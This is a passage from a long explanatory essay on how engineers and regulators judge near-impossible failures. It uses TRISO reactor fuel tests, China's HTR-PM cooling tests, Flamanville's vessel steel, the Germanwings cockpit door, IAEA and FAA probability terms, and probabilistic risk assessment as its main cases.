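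NuScale then submitted a more powerful version, the US460. To address the boron problem, it added more holes and slots to the riser, the central channel through which hot water leaves the core, so that water with and without boron would mix. It also added a system that supplies extra boron during long periods of passive cooling. The NRC would not review NuScale's computer predictions of the surges in the steam generators without test data, so the company supplied measurements from tests at an Italian laboratory in 2022. The NRC's advisory committee also made the surges a focus of its review.

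The NRC's staff gave the US460 a standard design approval in 2025. According to Power Magazine, this is less legally final than a certification, so the regulator can reopen an issue when somebody applies to build the plant. Neither the boron problem nor the steam generator problem weakens the claim about large pipes. NuScale changed the hardware to address the boron problem, but its answer on the steam generators depends more on tests and calculations that a working plant has yet to confirm.

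### Fuel that does not melt

TRISO fuel, the basis of many claims about "meltdown-proof" reactors, consists of particles about a millimetre across. Each has a kernel of uranium compound inside a porous carbon layer, which gives gases room to collect. The next layers out are dense carbon, silicon carbide and dense carbon again. Manufacturers press thousands of particles into graphite blocks or balls, and helium carries the heat away. A core contains billions of particles, according to *“Advanced” Isn’t Always Better* (Lyman, 2021), a critical study of new reactor types for the Union of Concerned Scientists.

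The claim that coated-particle fuel will not melt is nearly true in a reactor designed for it. Graphite does not melt at ordinary pressure, and the designs keep the fuel well below the melting point of the kernels. But people outside the plant are at risk from radioactive material that escapes, and a coating can fail or leak at temperatures far too low to melt anything. The useful measure is therefore the fraction of particles that fail at a given temperature.

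EPRI's *Uranium Oxycarbide (UCO) Tristructural Isotropic (TRISO) Coated Particle Fuel Performance* (2019) collects the main American measurements. Researchers irradiated the fuel in a test reactor in Idaho, then heated samples in a furnace for about 300 hours. They counted two kinds of damage. If the silicon carbide fails but a dense carbon layer survives, the particle can lose caesium but keeps its gases. The gases escape too if all three dense layers fail.

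| Condition | Particles tested | Silicon carbide failures (per 100,000) | Failures of all dense layers (per 100,000) | Upper limit for failures of all layers, at 95% confidence (per 100,000) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the test reactor | 412,336 | 8 (1.9) | at most 4 (1.0) | 2.3 |
| 1,600 °C | 45,804 | 3 (6.5) | 0 | 6.6 |
| 1,700 °C | 12,400 | 7 (56) | 0 | 25 |
| 1,800 °C | 26,028 | 24 (92) | 3 (12) | 30 |

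These are very good results. Typical reactor designs allow for complete failure of 20 particles in 100,000 during normal operation and 60 in 100,000 during an accident at 1,600 °C. The tests were also harsher than a real accident in some respects, since only a small part of a core would reach the peak temperature, and not for 300 hours. Still, the accident allowance would permit 600,000 failed particles in a core with a billion. The designers' safety calculations do not assume that the coatings are perfect. Some radioactive silver, europium and strontium also diffuses through intact coatings.

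Later tests broadly agree. Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Destructive PIE and Safety Testing of Six AGR-5/6/7 Capsule 2 Compacts* (2025) reports on fuel from the final American qualification campaign, with no failures in three samples at 1,600 °C and signs of one complete failure and two silicon carbide failures in a sample at 1,800 °C. Stempien, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Preliminary Results from Post-Irradiation Heating Tests*, heated four more samples to 1,600 °C. In the sample that had run hottest in the reactor, one particle's silicon carbide apparently failed after more than 200 hours.

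Older German fuel did worse in tests that copied the rapid rise and slow fall of temperature in an accident. EPRI reports that several particles failed completely in a fuel ball that peaked at 1,700 °C, and that at least one failed in each of two balls that peaked at about 1,620 °C. Those balls had been heavily used, perhaps at higher temperatures than the records showed, and their kernels were made of a different uranium compound. When the Americans repeated the 1,700 °C test with about 12,300 of their own particles, none failed.

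The experiments also revealed a failure mechanism that EPRI describes as significantly different from those in the computer models of the time. In most of the damaged American particles that researchers examined closely, the inner carbon layer had cracked, and palladium, a fission product, had collected at the crack and corroded through the silicon carbide.

The same research programme had an accident involving nickel, which attacks silicon carbide. In an earlier experiment, nickel had damaged a few particles, probably after leaking from the thermocouples that measured the temperature. Engineers changed the design rules for the last experiment, and *Initial Observations from Advanced Gas Reactor (AGR)-5/6/7 Capsule 1* (Stempien, Palmer and Pham, 2022) describes the changes as "intended to eliminate the possibility" of nickel attack. One rule allowed nickel in a thermocouple only if it stayed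 below 1,050 °C inside a protective metal sleeve. Calculations put the hottest of these thermocouples at about 1,028 °C.

A drawing error made the spacers around the graphite fuel holder too short. The holder could shift by about an eighth of a millimetre, enough to make one side much hotter than planned. Some thermocouples probably exceeded 1,200 °C along part of their length, but their readings did not show this because they measured the temperature only at their tips, near the cool end of the holder. The operators also raised the temperature during the run because they believed the particles had considerable margin. Many particles failed, most likely from nickel attack.

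Stempien et al. rightly blame the test capsule, since the fuel itself seems to have been sound. A power reactor need not have nickel thermocouples beside its fuel. But the rule was sensible, and it failed because the capsule as built differed from the one in the calculation, which is the same kind of reason the Norwegian frigate's watertight deck failed.

Air and water are more serious hazards for a working reactor. The furnace tests took place in dry helium, so the table gives no failure fractions for either. Air that enters through a broken pipe oxidises the hot graphite, which releases heat and eats away the material around the particles. Steam reacts with hot graphite to form hydrogen and carbon monoxide, which can burn. Water also slows neutrons, which speeds up the chain reaction in many gas-cooled cores. Operators of an ordinary reactor can flood an overheating core with water, but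 Lyman points out that they cannot do this in a gas-cooled one.

In 1978 a leaking steam generator let more than 20 tonnes of water into the core of the AVR, a small German pebble-bed test reactor. Designers argue that dense nuclear graphite burns poorly, that only a limited amount of air can get in, and that placing the steam generator below the core makes flooding less likely. These are reasonable arguments about how much damage to expect, but they do not rule out accidents in which air or water enters the core.

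### The 2023 tests at Shidao Bay

China's HTR-PM, at Shidao Bay in Shandong province, is the best evidence so far that a reactor of this kind can lose its cooling without damage. It has two reactors filled with graphite balls containing TRISO fuel. Rising fuel temperature weakens the chain reaction. Decay heat then spreads through the graphite to the steel vessel, then to cooling panels in the surrounding cavity. Water circulates through the panels without pumps. The core is narrow and produces little power for its volume, so heat can escape fast enough to prevent damage.

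In August and September 2023, engineers from Tsinghua University tested each reactor in turn by running it at 200 megawatts of heat and switching off its power supply. According to GRS, a German reactor safety organisation, this stopped both the helium blowers and the pumps that feed water to the steam generator. The team tracked the temperatures for about two days. Both reactors cooled down naturally, as Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2024) reported in the journal *Joule*. Earlier demonstrations had used test reactors of no more than 45 megawatts, according to The Chemical Engineer's *Chinese nuclear reactor completes world-first passive cooling test*.

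The design removes the need for powered cooling to keep the core from melting after a shutdown. Tsinghua University describes the results as the first confirmation that commercial-scale "inherently safe" reactors exist, which claims more than the tests showed. The university's announcement calls them "loss-of-coolant" tests, but the engineers only stopped forcing the helium to circulate and did not let it out. Helium under pressure still carries heat around the core by natural circulation. If a pipe broke and the pressure fell, the helium would carry far less heat and the fuel would get hotter.

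The tests also left out air entering through a break, water entering from a steam generator, and a sudden increase in the chain reaction, for example from a withdrawn control rod. Nobody could reasonably ask a utility to break a main pipe for an experiment, so the safety case for those accidents depends on calculation, supported by smaller experiments. During the tests, the reactors were running below their design power of 250 megawatts each, and their fuel was fairly new because the plant had been producing electricity for less than two years.

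### The argument over "meltdown-proof" reactors

Supporters of TRISO reactors often state their case in nearly absolute terms. Lyman quotes an industry alliance as saying that the fuel's properties "eliminate concerns of fuel damage" that could lead to a significant release. X-energy writes in *The Most Robust Nuclear Fuel on Earth* that the safety of its Xe-100 reactor rests on "the immovable laws of physics and thermodynamics". It plans a 400-metre emergency zone around the reactor, compared with 10 miles for a conventional American plant. The American Nuclear Society's *Chinese pebble-bed reactor passes “meltdown” test* more carefully describes the Chinese design as "meltdown proof" in concept.

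Lyman accepts much of the physics. In his account, the core of a gas-cooled reactor heats up slowly, perhaps over tens of hours, whereas the fuel of an ordinary reactor can reach its failure temperature within minutes in the worst case. But he objects that the developers use the fuel's strength to justify leaving out another barrier. Instead of the strong, leak-tight containment building of a conventional reactor, the gas-cooled designs have a weaker building that filters its exhaust, so public safety depends heavily on the fuel particles.

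He then questions whether the fuel would stay below 1,600 °C, the highest temperature at which he considers its performance well established. Calculations for the 200-megawatt version of the Xe-100 put the peak above 1,700 °C after a loss of helium pressure, and the designers would have to cut the power to 165 megawatts to meet the limit. Such calculations can also be wrong. At the AVR, researchers expected a maximum of 1,070 °C. They sent balls containing wires with different melting points through the core, and in many of the balls every wire melted, even those with a melting point of 1,280 °C. A later estimate put the true peak as high as 1,420 °C.

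The furnace tests weaken the objection about temperature. No particle failed completely at 1,700 °C, and even the upper limit on the failure rate, 25 in 100,000, is below what designers allow for at 1,600 °C. The silicon carbide failed more often, which would let more caesium escape, but the data show no sign of a sudden rise in failures just above 1,600 °C. Cooling has also worked twice at full scale in China. Japan's atomic energy agency, JAEA, stopped the forced cooling of its gas-cooled test reactor without inserting the control rods, and the fuel stayed below 1,600 °C.

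Lyman's other objections have held up better. Neither the Chinese nor the Japanese test let air or water into the core. Fuel balls are still hard to monitor as they move through a reactor, and a batch of badly made fuel would undermine the whole safety argument. The NRC approved the American particle data, but its *Final Safety Evaluation* limits the conclusions to the particles themselves, within the range of conditions tested. Each reactor designer still has to make a safety case for the finished fuel and the plant around it.

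By 2026 regulators were nevertheless relying heavily on the fuel for safety. Kaufman's Canary Media article *A safer nuclear fuel is gaining steam* reports that the NRC approved construction of two Kairos Power reactors, which use TRISO fuel and molten salt coolant, without requiring a concrete dome. In Kaufman's paraphrase, a meltdown was "so impossible to fathom" that the dome was unnecessary. Jeremy Bowen, the NRC official he interviewed, spoke only of "minimal risk of a radiation release". The evidence can support Bowen's claim but not the paraphrase. Paul Dickman, a former chief of staff to the NRC's chair, told Kaufman that the new rules put "a lot of reliance on the fuel", whose performance remains largely untested at commercial scale.

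### The cockpit door

A measure can also remove one failure mode and create another, as with the boron in NuScale's reactor. Aviation has a much worse example. After hijackers seized four airliners on 11 September 2001, regulators required cockpit doors that could withstand force and gunfire. When locked, these doors make it very hard for a passenger to storm the cockpit.

The designers had considered that the pilots might need help. On the Airbus A320, a crew member in the cabin can enter an emergency code on a keypad, and the cockpit door unlocks after a short delay if nobody inside responds, so the crew can get in if both pilots have fainted. Because a hijacker might force a flight attendant to reveal the code, a pilot can refuse entry by moving a switch, which also disables the keypad for several minutes. The door also unlocks if the electricity fails. These features make sense as long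 as the threat is outside the cockpit.

On 24 March 2015, the captain of Germanwings Flight 9525 from Barcelona to Düsseldorf left the cockpit. The co-pilot, Andreas Lubitz, locked the door and set the autopilot to descend to 100 feet. The captain asked to be let in and then tried to break the door down, but it held, as its designers intended. About ten minutes after the descent began, the aircraft hit a mountainside in the French Alps, killing all 150 people on board.

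Pilots could deliberately crash an airliner before 2001, but the new doors removed the chance of a locked-out colleague getting back in to stop them. This had already happened in November 2013, when the captain of a Mozambican airliner locked out the co-pilot and flew the aircraft into the ground in Namibia, killing 33 people.

The Germanwings crash does not show that reinforced cockpit doors were a mistake. No hijacker has repeated the attacks of 2001, but airport screening and passengers' behaviour have changed too, so nobody can say how much the doors contributed. Within days of the crash, the European aviation safety agency recommended that two people be in the cockpit at all times, which usually meant that a flight attendant went in when a pilot came out. German airlines dropped the rule in 2017, arguing that it had not made flying safer and that it required the door to be open more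 often and for longer.

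## "Practically eliminated" and "extremely improbable": regulators' terms for near-impossibility

Every reactor and airliner can still fail in some ways, and regulators have to decide how unlikely the worst failures must be. Nuclear regulators require designers to show that certain accidents are "practically eliminated", while aviation regulators require any failure that would destroy an aircraft to be "extremely improbable". Both terms have written definitions, and neither definition requires the accident to be impossible.

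### Accidents too severe to manage

The IAEA's *Design Extension Conditions and the Concept of Practical Elimination*, a 2024 safety guide mainly for new water-cooled plants, gives the fullest account of the nuclear term "practically eliminated". The term applies only to sequences of events that could cause an early or large release of radioactive material and that designers cannot mitigate by reasonably practicable means. A release is early if people nearby need protection, such as evacuation, but would probably not get it in time. It is large if protective measures limited in time and area would not be enough.

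Core melt alone does not meet this description. The IAEA requires designers to assume that the core may melt and to provide equipment that keeps the radioactive material inside the containment. If that equipment works, the owner loses a reactor but the neighbours can stay in the area or return to it fairly soon. The concept covers accidents in which the containment fails, or in which the radioactive material finds a way around it. The guide sorts them into five groups:

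| Group | Example |
|---|---|
| Sudden core damage that leads to early containment failure | The reactor vessel bursts |
| Other early containment failure | Hydrogen from overheated fuel explodes |
| Late containment failure | Molten fuel eats through the concrete floor |
| Containment bypass | The fuel melts during maintenance, while the equipment hatch is open |
| Severe damage to used fuel in its storage pool | The pool loses its water |

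In many designs, workers could not close the equipment hatch fast enough to stop a release. The only protection in that case is to prevent the fuel from melting.

The IAEA recommends two searches to find the sequences that belong in each group. One starts from physical effects that could break the containment, such as an explosion, and works back to their causes. The other starts from every known sequence that could lead to a severe accident and checks whether the containment would survive. Using both can reveal sequences that one alone would miss, but the result is still a finite list.

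### Two ways to show it

A designer can show that a sequence is physically impossible or show "with a high level of confidence" that it is extremely unlikely. The IAEA prefers physical impossibility but expects it to be demonstrable only in very specific cases. An argument for physical impossibility must rest on the laws of nature and the inherent characteristics of the reactor. It may not rely on operator actions or on active components, such as pumps or valves that have to operate.

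The same accident can count as physically impossible in one reactor design but only as extremely unlikely in another. If a core melts while the reactor is at high pressure, molten fuel can spray out when the vessel fails and heat the air in the containment enough to threaten the building. In a pressurised heavy-water reactor, the fuel sits in many separate pressure tubes, which fail quickly when they overheat and release the pressure before much of the core has melted. The IAEA therefore counts the high-pressure spray as physically impossible there. In a reactor with a single large vessel, operators or automatic systems have to open valves to release the pressure. Because valves can stick and operators can act too late, the designer can claim only that the spray is extremely unlikely.

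Even a claim of physical impossibility depends on a description of the plant. One of the IAEA's examples is a runaway chain reaction caused by water without boron entering the core. The designer can rule it out by showing that only a limited volume of such water could get in. The physics is well established, but the volume depends on tanks, pipes and any other source of boron-free water. In NuScale's design, the reactor's passive cooling turned out to be one such source.

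For most sequences, the designer has to take the second route, which combines engineering judgement, physical analysis and probability estimates. Operators may play a part, but the IAEA wants few of their actions to be essential. The designer also has to examine whether operators would have the information, time and tolerable working conditions to act.

Meeting a probability target is not enough. A designer who calculates that hydrogen will break the containment once in ten million years must still consider reasonable further protection, such as devices that combine hydrogen with oxygen before it can build up. The calculation rests on models of molten fuel, steam and gas that experiments have only partly tested. The IAEA also wants designers to add up the probabilities of the accident sequences before comparing them with any target for releases, so that a designer can't divide one accident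 into twenty variants and declare each rare enough.

The guide gives no figure of its own for "extremely unlikely". Modro, Bajs and Lyubarski, in *Defence in Depth and Practical Elimination of Early and Large Releases*, cite an earlier IAEA report that says the latest designs can keep the frequency of early or large releases below one in a million per reactor-year for accidents that start inside the plant. They say this may seem too high for something "practically eliminated", but nobody has agreed on a better target. If 400 reactors ran for 60 years at that frequency, the chance of at least one such release would be about 2.4%. Earthquakes and floods would add to that chance, and their frequencies are harder to estimate.

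The IAEA states explicitly that practical elimination does not permit abolishing the emergency plan. Modro and colleagues see no justification for dropping it while the means of demonstrating practical elimination are so limited. If the demonstration contains a mistake, people living near the plant will depend on the plan.

### Where the term came from

French and German safety advisers used the term "practically eliminated" in 1993, while working out a common approach to the next generation of pressurised-water reactors. The result was the European Pressurised Reactor, or EPR. Detailed guidelines followed in 2000. If designers could not show that a core melt with a large early release was physically impossible, the guidelines required them to take measures to design it out.

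Modro and colleagues trace the IAEA's use of "practically eliminated" to a 1999 statement of basic safety principles by the agency's advisers, which also said that safety is never absolute. The advisers evidently saw no contradiction. A 2004 guide on containment buildings listed accidents that new plants should practically eliminate, including steam explosions and hydrogen detonations. In 2012 the IAEA required practical elimination for new designs. A few years later, Modro and colleagues complained that designers had no specific guidance on how to demonstrate it. The 2024 guide supplies much of that guidance but leaves the numerical limits to national regulators.

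### A vessel that must not burst

The reactor pressure vessel is the hardest case for the concept. In a pressurised-water reactor, this steel cylinder has walls about 20 centimetres thick and holds the core and its cooling water at about 150 times atmospheric pressure. If it burst, the core would lose its water at once, and no emergency system could refill the broken vessel. Flying steel or a pressure wave could also break the containment. The IAEA calls this a very exceptional initiating event, because designers provide no equipment to deal with it.

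The whole case therefore depends on the vessel not bursting. A burst is physically possible, so the designer has to show that it is extremely unlikely, mostly with evidence about the quality of the steel. Manufacturers must choose a suitable alloy, forge it with as few defects as possible and make sure it can tolerate those that remain. Engineers must know how those defects grow. Operators must avoid sudden cooling under pressure, watch continuously for leaks and inspect the vessel throughout its life. British engineers call the resulting claim "incredibility of failure", and French and German engineers call it "break preclusion".

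The requirement to tolerate defects has a simple mathematical basis. A crack in loaded steel concentrates the stress at its tip. In the simplest model, the intensity of this stress is

*K* = *Y* σ √(π*a*)

where σ is the stress in the wall, *a* is the depth of the crack and *Y* is a number that depends on its shape. The crack runs through the steel when *K* reaches the steel's toughness, *K*c. The deepest crack the wall can tolerate is therefore

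*a*c = (1/π) (*K*c / *Y*σ)²

Tolerable crack depth is proportional to the square of toughness, so steel that is 20% less tough can tolerate a crack only 64% as deep (0.8² = 0.64). Inspectors then have to find smaller cracks, and a growing crack takes less time to become dangerous.

Engineers can turn this into a probability by estimating how toughness, stress and crack depth vary from place to place. The IAEA accepts such calculations as a supplement to the evidence about quality, but they cannot replace that evidence because the estimates apply only to steel made as designed.

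### The steel at Flamanville 3

Flamanville 3, in Normandy, is France's first EPR. Construction began in December 2007 and workers installed the reactor vessel in January 2014, according to World Nuclear News' *Flamanville EPR reaches full power*. Later that year the vessel's manufacturer, Areva, tested a dome made in the same way as the vessel's top and bottom. The results indicated a zone with too much carbon, which reduces the steel's toughness, according to Power Technology's *EDF to continue construction on French nuclear facility despite anomaly concerns*. The carbon content was about 0.30% instead of the intended 0.22%. In a standard test that breaks a small bar with a swinging hammer, some samples absorbed only 36 joules of energy, below the required 60.

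The cause was carbon segregation. When a large steel ingot cools, carbon collects in the part that solidifies last. The manufacturer cuts off the worst of this material, but here some of it ended up in the centre of the domes. The defect had been in the steel since it was forged, but the tests revealed it only after the vessel was in the building.

Areva cut up similar domes and tested them extensively to find out how tough the affected steel was. In October 2017 the French nuclear regulator, ASN, concluded that it was tough enough for the vessel to enter service, provided that the owner, EDF, carried out additional inspections. EDF could do these inspections on the bottom dome, but nobody had shown that it could do them on the vessel head, the removable lid, which has many openings for control rods and instruments. ASN therefore allowed EDF to use the head only until the end of 2024. Construction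 then fell further behind, and in 2023 ASN moved the deadline for replacing the head to the first refuelling shutdown.

The reactor started up and reached full power with the original head. On 22 April, ASN's successor ASNR (2026) authorised a vessel head modification that EDF had requested in July 2024. In its summary of 2025, ASNR expected EDF to begin an ambitious programme of inspections and equipment replacement during the first refuelling shutdown, in autumn 2026. Nuclear Engineering International's *Flamanville EPR hits full power* puts the shutdown slightly later, at the end of 2026 or in early 2027.

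Critics of "incredibility of failure" can fairly say that the claim relied on the quality of manufacture, which turned out to be flawed. Areva found the fault only after installation, when replacing the vessel would have been extremely difficult, and both the company and the regulator had strong reasons to hope that the steel would pass. But the claim never depended on perfect steel. The design included a margin for imperfections, and the tests measured how much of it was left. The claim about the vessel still stood, but it now relied on new evidence, and the regulator set a time limit on the use of the head, the one part that EDF could not inspect adequately.

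### One in a billion per flight hour

Aviation regulators start from the effect of a failure and set a limit on how often it may happen. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance from the American aviation regulator, gives these limits for the systems of large aircraft:

| Severity | Typical effect | Permitted likelihood | Average probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | Probable | about 1 in 1,000 or less |
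| Major | Significant loss of safety margin, possibly injuries | Remote | about 1 in 100,000 or less |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injury to a few people | Extremely remote | about 1 in 10 million or less |
| Catastrophic | Several deaths, usually loss of the aircraft | Extremely improbable | about 1 in a billion or less |

For the two strictest limits, "about" means that the FAA may accept a result up to three times the stated figure, because data on component failures are rarely precise.

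The one in a billion goes back to Concorde. In the 1960s British regulators put the rate of severe accidents at roughly one per million flight hours, and estimated that about a tenth of them came from faults in aircraft systems. They concluded that Concorde's systems should cause fewer than one severe accident in ten million hours. Adding up every possible hazard to check this total proved too laborious. The regulators therefore assumed that an aircraft had no more than a hundred catastrophic failure conditions, such as an unwanted movement of the rudder, and gave each an equal share:

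1/1,000,000 × 1/10 × 1/100 = 1/1,000,000,000

The FAA adopted the approach in 1982. The weakest number in the derivation is the assumed hundred catastrophic failure conditions per aircraft. An aircraft with a thousand such conditions, each at the limit, would average one catastrophic accident per million hours from its systems alone, which was the rate for all causes in the original estimate. The FAA keeps the figure because the level of safety achieved in service has remained acceptable. That is good evidence for the method as a whole, but it cannot show how much the figure contributed.

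The FAA also defines "extremely improbable" in words, as a failure condition that nobody expects to occur during the total operational life of all aircraft of a type. For a very large fleet, this definition is stricter than the numerical one. If 10,000 aircraft of a type each fly 60,000 hours, they fly 600 million hours in total, and a failure condition with a probability of exactly one in a billion per hour has about a 45% chance of happening at least once.

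The reactor figure of one in a million per year equals roughly one in nine billion per hour. It also covers all early or large releases from internal causes together, while the aviation figure applies to each failure condition separately. The stricter figure for reactors is reasonable, since a large release can make a district uninhabitable.

### Why the number is not enough

A second rule is that no single failure, however unlikely, may cause a catastrophic failure. Designers have to assume that any one component will fail during a flight and ensure that the aircraft survives.

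Without this rule, a manufacturer could let the whole aircraft depend on one valve and present a calculation that the valve fails once in a billion hours. No test programme flies close to a billion hours, so the calculation could be wrong by a factor of a thousand without anybody noticing. With a second, independent valve, an error in either valve's estimated failure rate is much less likely to be fatal.

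The single-failure rule would not be enough by itself either. An aircraft that can survive the loss of either of two independent parts satisfies the rule. But if each part fails on one flight in a thousand, and flights last an hour, the aircraft will lose both on one flight in a million, a thousand times more often than is allowed.

The FAA counts a group of failures as a single failure if the manufacturer cannot show that they are independent. For example, if two hydraulic pumps draw the same contaminated fluid, the failure of both counts as one failure.

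The single-failure rule has a narrow exception for failures that any knowledgeable, experienced person would say could not happen. The FAA does not allow manufacturers to use probabilities to argue for this exception. The rule also excludes the aircraft's main structure. A wing, much like a reactor vessel, cannot have a backup, so separate regulations deal with it in a similar way, through strength, damage tolerance and inspection.

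A 1991 crash exposed a gap between the two rules. A Lauda Air Boeing 767 took off with undetected contamination in a control valve for one of its thrust reversers, which redirect engine thrust to slow an aircraft after landing. According to the FAA's 2022 rule proposal, *System Safety Assessments*, a short circuit then combined with the contaminated valve to deploy the reverser in flight, and all 223 people on board died. While the contamination remained undetected, one more failure was enough to cause a disaster.

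The FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024), the final version of those rules, took effect in September 2024. European regulators had adopted similar criteria in 2020. Manufacturers must now eliminate such hidden failures where practical. Where two failures together would be catastrophic and one can stay hidden for more than one flight, the FAA's guidance limits the chance that the hidden failure is present to one in a thousand, and the chance of the other failure to about one in 100,000 per flight hour.

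An FAA example shows how the new criterion differs from the old one. One part fails four times per million hours and is checked every 1,000 hours, so the chance that it has already failed can reach four in a thousand. A second part has a 2.5 in ten million chance of failing during a flight of two and a half hours. The chance of both failures is therefore up to one in a billion per flight, which would satisfy the old criterion. The design does not meet the new one because the first failure can stay hidden too long. Checking the first part every 250 hours would reduce the chance that it has already failed to at most one in a thousand, which is within the limit.

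The figure of one in a billion assumes that the manufacturer builds the aircraft to the approved design and that airlines operate and maintain it by the approved procedures. The FAA considers it infeasible to quantify mistakes by pilots and mechanics, so manufacturers address those through judgement and tests. The analysis also excludes sabotage, so a pilot who locks a colleague out of the cockpit can still deliberately crash an aircraft that meets every limit in the table.

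### Whether "eliminated" misleads the public

Most people would take "eliminated" to mean that an accident can no longer happen. Adding "practically" does little to correct them, because it can mean "in practice" or "almost", and readers tend to drop it, as the Titanic's passengers did. Engineers do too, as when an annex to the IAEA's guide describes an accident that "could also be considered as eliminated" once a designer has shown that the core has certain properties.

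The term also does not show which route the designer took. A resident who hears that two accidents are practically eliminated cannot tell that one is impossible in that type of reactor, while the other depends on sound steel and regular inspections for 60 years. The second claim can weaken as the plant ages or new evidence appears, as it did at Flamanville, but the public would have no reason to expect this.

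The main argument for the term is its effect on designers. If a regulator asked only for a hydrogen explosion to be rare, a designer could calculate a low probability and do nothing more. A designer who is required to practically eliminate the explosion has to look for ways to prevent it, even when the calculated probability is already low. Designers have responded with equipment such as hydrogen recombiners, dedicated pressure-relief valves and core catchers (structures that hold and cool molten fuel). The term also has a precise definition, which engineers who use it at work can be expected to know.

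These are good reasons for the requirement, but they do not depend on the word. "Extremely improbable" places demands on aircraft designers that are at least as definite, and a passenger who hears it understands that the event could happen. Replacing an established term in international standards and national regulations would also cause confusion, so the IAEA's term will probably stay. Operators and regulators can avoid most public misunderstanding by giving the reason along with the term. For a reactor vessel, they could say that a burst would overwhelm the plant's safety systems, that they consider it extremely unlikely because of how the vessel was made and tested, and that this judgement depends on continued inspections.

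## Probabilistic risk assessment: putting numbers on the risk that remains

Engineers calculate how often a rare accident will happen by breaking it down into more common failures whose frequencies they can measure. They do this because nobody can check a limit such as one large release per million reactor-years (a reactor-year is one reactor operating for one year) by waiting to see how often releases happen. Americans call this method probabilistic risk assessment (PRA), and the IAEA calls it probabilistic safety assessment. It applies Kaplan and Garrick's three questions about risk to thousands of accident sequences at once.

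### A power cut at an imaginary reactor

An event tree starts with an initiating event and branches at each system that should respond, depending on whether it works. For example, suppose a reactor loses grid power 0.03 times a year, or about once in 33 years (all figures here are invented). Either of two diesel generators can then power the cooling system. If both fail, the operators can use a steam-driven backup pump. Each generator fails with probability 0.02 and the pump with probability 0.05. If all three fail, the core overheats.

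To find how often this happens, the analyst multiplies along the branch:

0.03 × 0.02 × 0.02 × 0.05 = 0.0000006

That is 6 in 10 million a year.

The figure of 0.02 for a diesel comes from a fault tree, which traces a failure back to its causes. An "or" gate joins causes that are each enough to produce the failure. The diesel might fail to start (0.008), stop soon after starting (0.007) or be out of service for maintenance (0.005). Because these probabilities are small, the analyst can add them to get 0.02. An "and" gate joins failures that must all occur, such as the loss of both diesels, and the analyst multiplies their probabilities.

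Multiplying is correct only if the failures are independent. A good fault tree reveals some of the exceptions. If both diesels draw fuel from one tank, "tank empty" appears under each of them, and the analyst counts it as a single event that stops both. Other shared causes are harder to draw, such as a technician who makes the same mistake on both engines, or a batch of bad bearings. Engineers often allow for these with a beta factor, β, the fraction of a component's failures that also disable its twin. If *q* is the probability that one diesel fails, then

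P(both fail) ≈ β*q* + ((1 − β)*q*)²

With β at 5%, this comes to 0.001 + 0.019², or about 0.00136, compared with 0.0004 for independent diesels. The core damage frequency rises to about 2 in a million a year.

| What happens after the grid fails | Times per million years, independent diesels | Times per million years, 5% common-cause |
|---|---|---|
| At least one diesel works | about 30,000 | about 30,000 |
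| Both diesels fail, the pump works | 11 | 39 |
| Both diesels and the pump fail | 0.6 | 2 |

Common causes account for 5% of each diesel's failures but nearly three quarters of the cases in which both fail. That 5% is therefore one of the most important numbers in the calculation. It is also one of the hardest to measure, because double failures are so rare that analysts have to pool records from many plants.

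### From core damage to harm outside the plant

A Level 1 PRA calculates the core damage frequency by adding up the frequencies of all the sequences that end in core damage. A Level 2 PRA then estimates how often radioactive material would escape from the containment, how much would escape, and when. A Level 3 PRA uses the weather, the surrounding population and any evacuation to estimate deaths, illnesses and contaminated land. As the NRC explains, each level takes the results of the one before as its starting conditions, so a mistake in Level 1 carries through to Level 3.

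If the imaginary reactor's containment failed in a tenth of core-damage accidents, a release would occur about twice in 10 million years. For American plants, *Probabilistic Risk Assessment and Regulatory Decisionmaking* (Siu, Stutzke and colleagues, 2016), a set of answers by NRC specialists to common questions, gives median estimates of 5 in 100,000 per reactor-year for core damage and 3 in a million for a large early release. Roughly one core-damage accident in fifteen would therefore cause such a release, a proportion similar to the imaginary reactor's.

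Analysts usually stop the Level 1 calculation before the fuel melts. In one major study, they counted a pressurised-water reactor's core as damaged once the water had fallen to the top of the fuel and was not expected to be restored soon. Operators might still save some of those cores, but most PRAs make little allowance for this.

### The Reactor Safety Study and its critics

The British engineer F. R. Farmer proposed the general approach in 1967. Safety engineers at the time divided accidents into "credible" and "incredible" ones, and a plant had to withstand only the credible ones. Farmer wanted to cover the whole range of accidents and give each one a probability.

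The first full application of probabilistic risk assessment was the Reactor Safety Study, also known by its report number, WASH-1400. The U.S. Atomic Energy Commission began it in 1972 under Norman Rasmussen, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. It took about 60 people three years and cost four million dollars. The American Nuclear Society's history, *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, reports that commission adviser Stephen Hanauer wondered, "Do we dare undertake such a study till we really know how?"

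Rasmussen's team put the chance of a core melt at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year. They also changed engineers' ideas about where the danger lay. They found that small pipe breaks could matter more than the sudden break of a large pipe, which designers had concentrated on, because small breaks were more likely. Human error and common-cause failures also turned out to be important, as did some equipment that regulators had not classed as safety equipment.

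The public heard much more about the comparisons in the executive summary of the NRC's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975). The summary put an American's annual chance of dying in a reactor accident, with 100 plants running, at 1 in 5 billion, compared with 1 in 4,000 for a motor accident. Its graphs of deaths included only those soon after a release, and it discussed later cancers separately. A note under the graphs put the uncertainty in the probabilities at a factor of five in either direction.

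The NRC, which had by then taken over the commission's regulatory work, asked a panel under the physicist Harold Lewis to review the study. In *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) could not tell whether the study's probabilities were too high or too low, but they were certain that its error bounds were in general "greatly understated". The study's team had too little data, weak statistics and no adequate way to estimate common-cause failures. The panel was also unconvinced that fires, earthquakes and accidents started by human error contributed almost nothing to the risk.

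Some of the errors raised the estimated risk. The team had often chosen pessimistic values out of regulatory habit, and had assumed that operators would not improvise. When a fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama disabled much of the safety equipment in 1975, the operators found other ways to cool the core. Lewis said in an interview for The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *Nuclear Reactors* that the panel had no reason to think Rasmussen's group had overstated or understated the risk, only that it had greatly understated the uncertainty.

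Supporters of the study objected that the panel did not say whether the total risk estimate was too high or too low. Science Applications, Inc.'s *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review of the Reactor Safety* argues that the average was most likely too high by a factor of 12. But it also argues that the error bars were too small by a factor of 13, so the two sides agreed on the main point, that the study understated its uncertainty.

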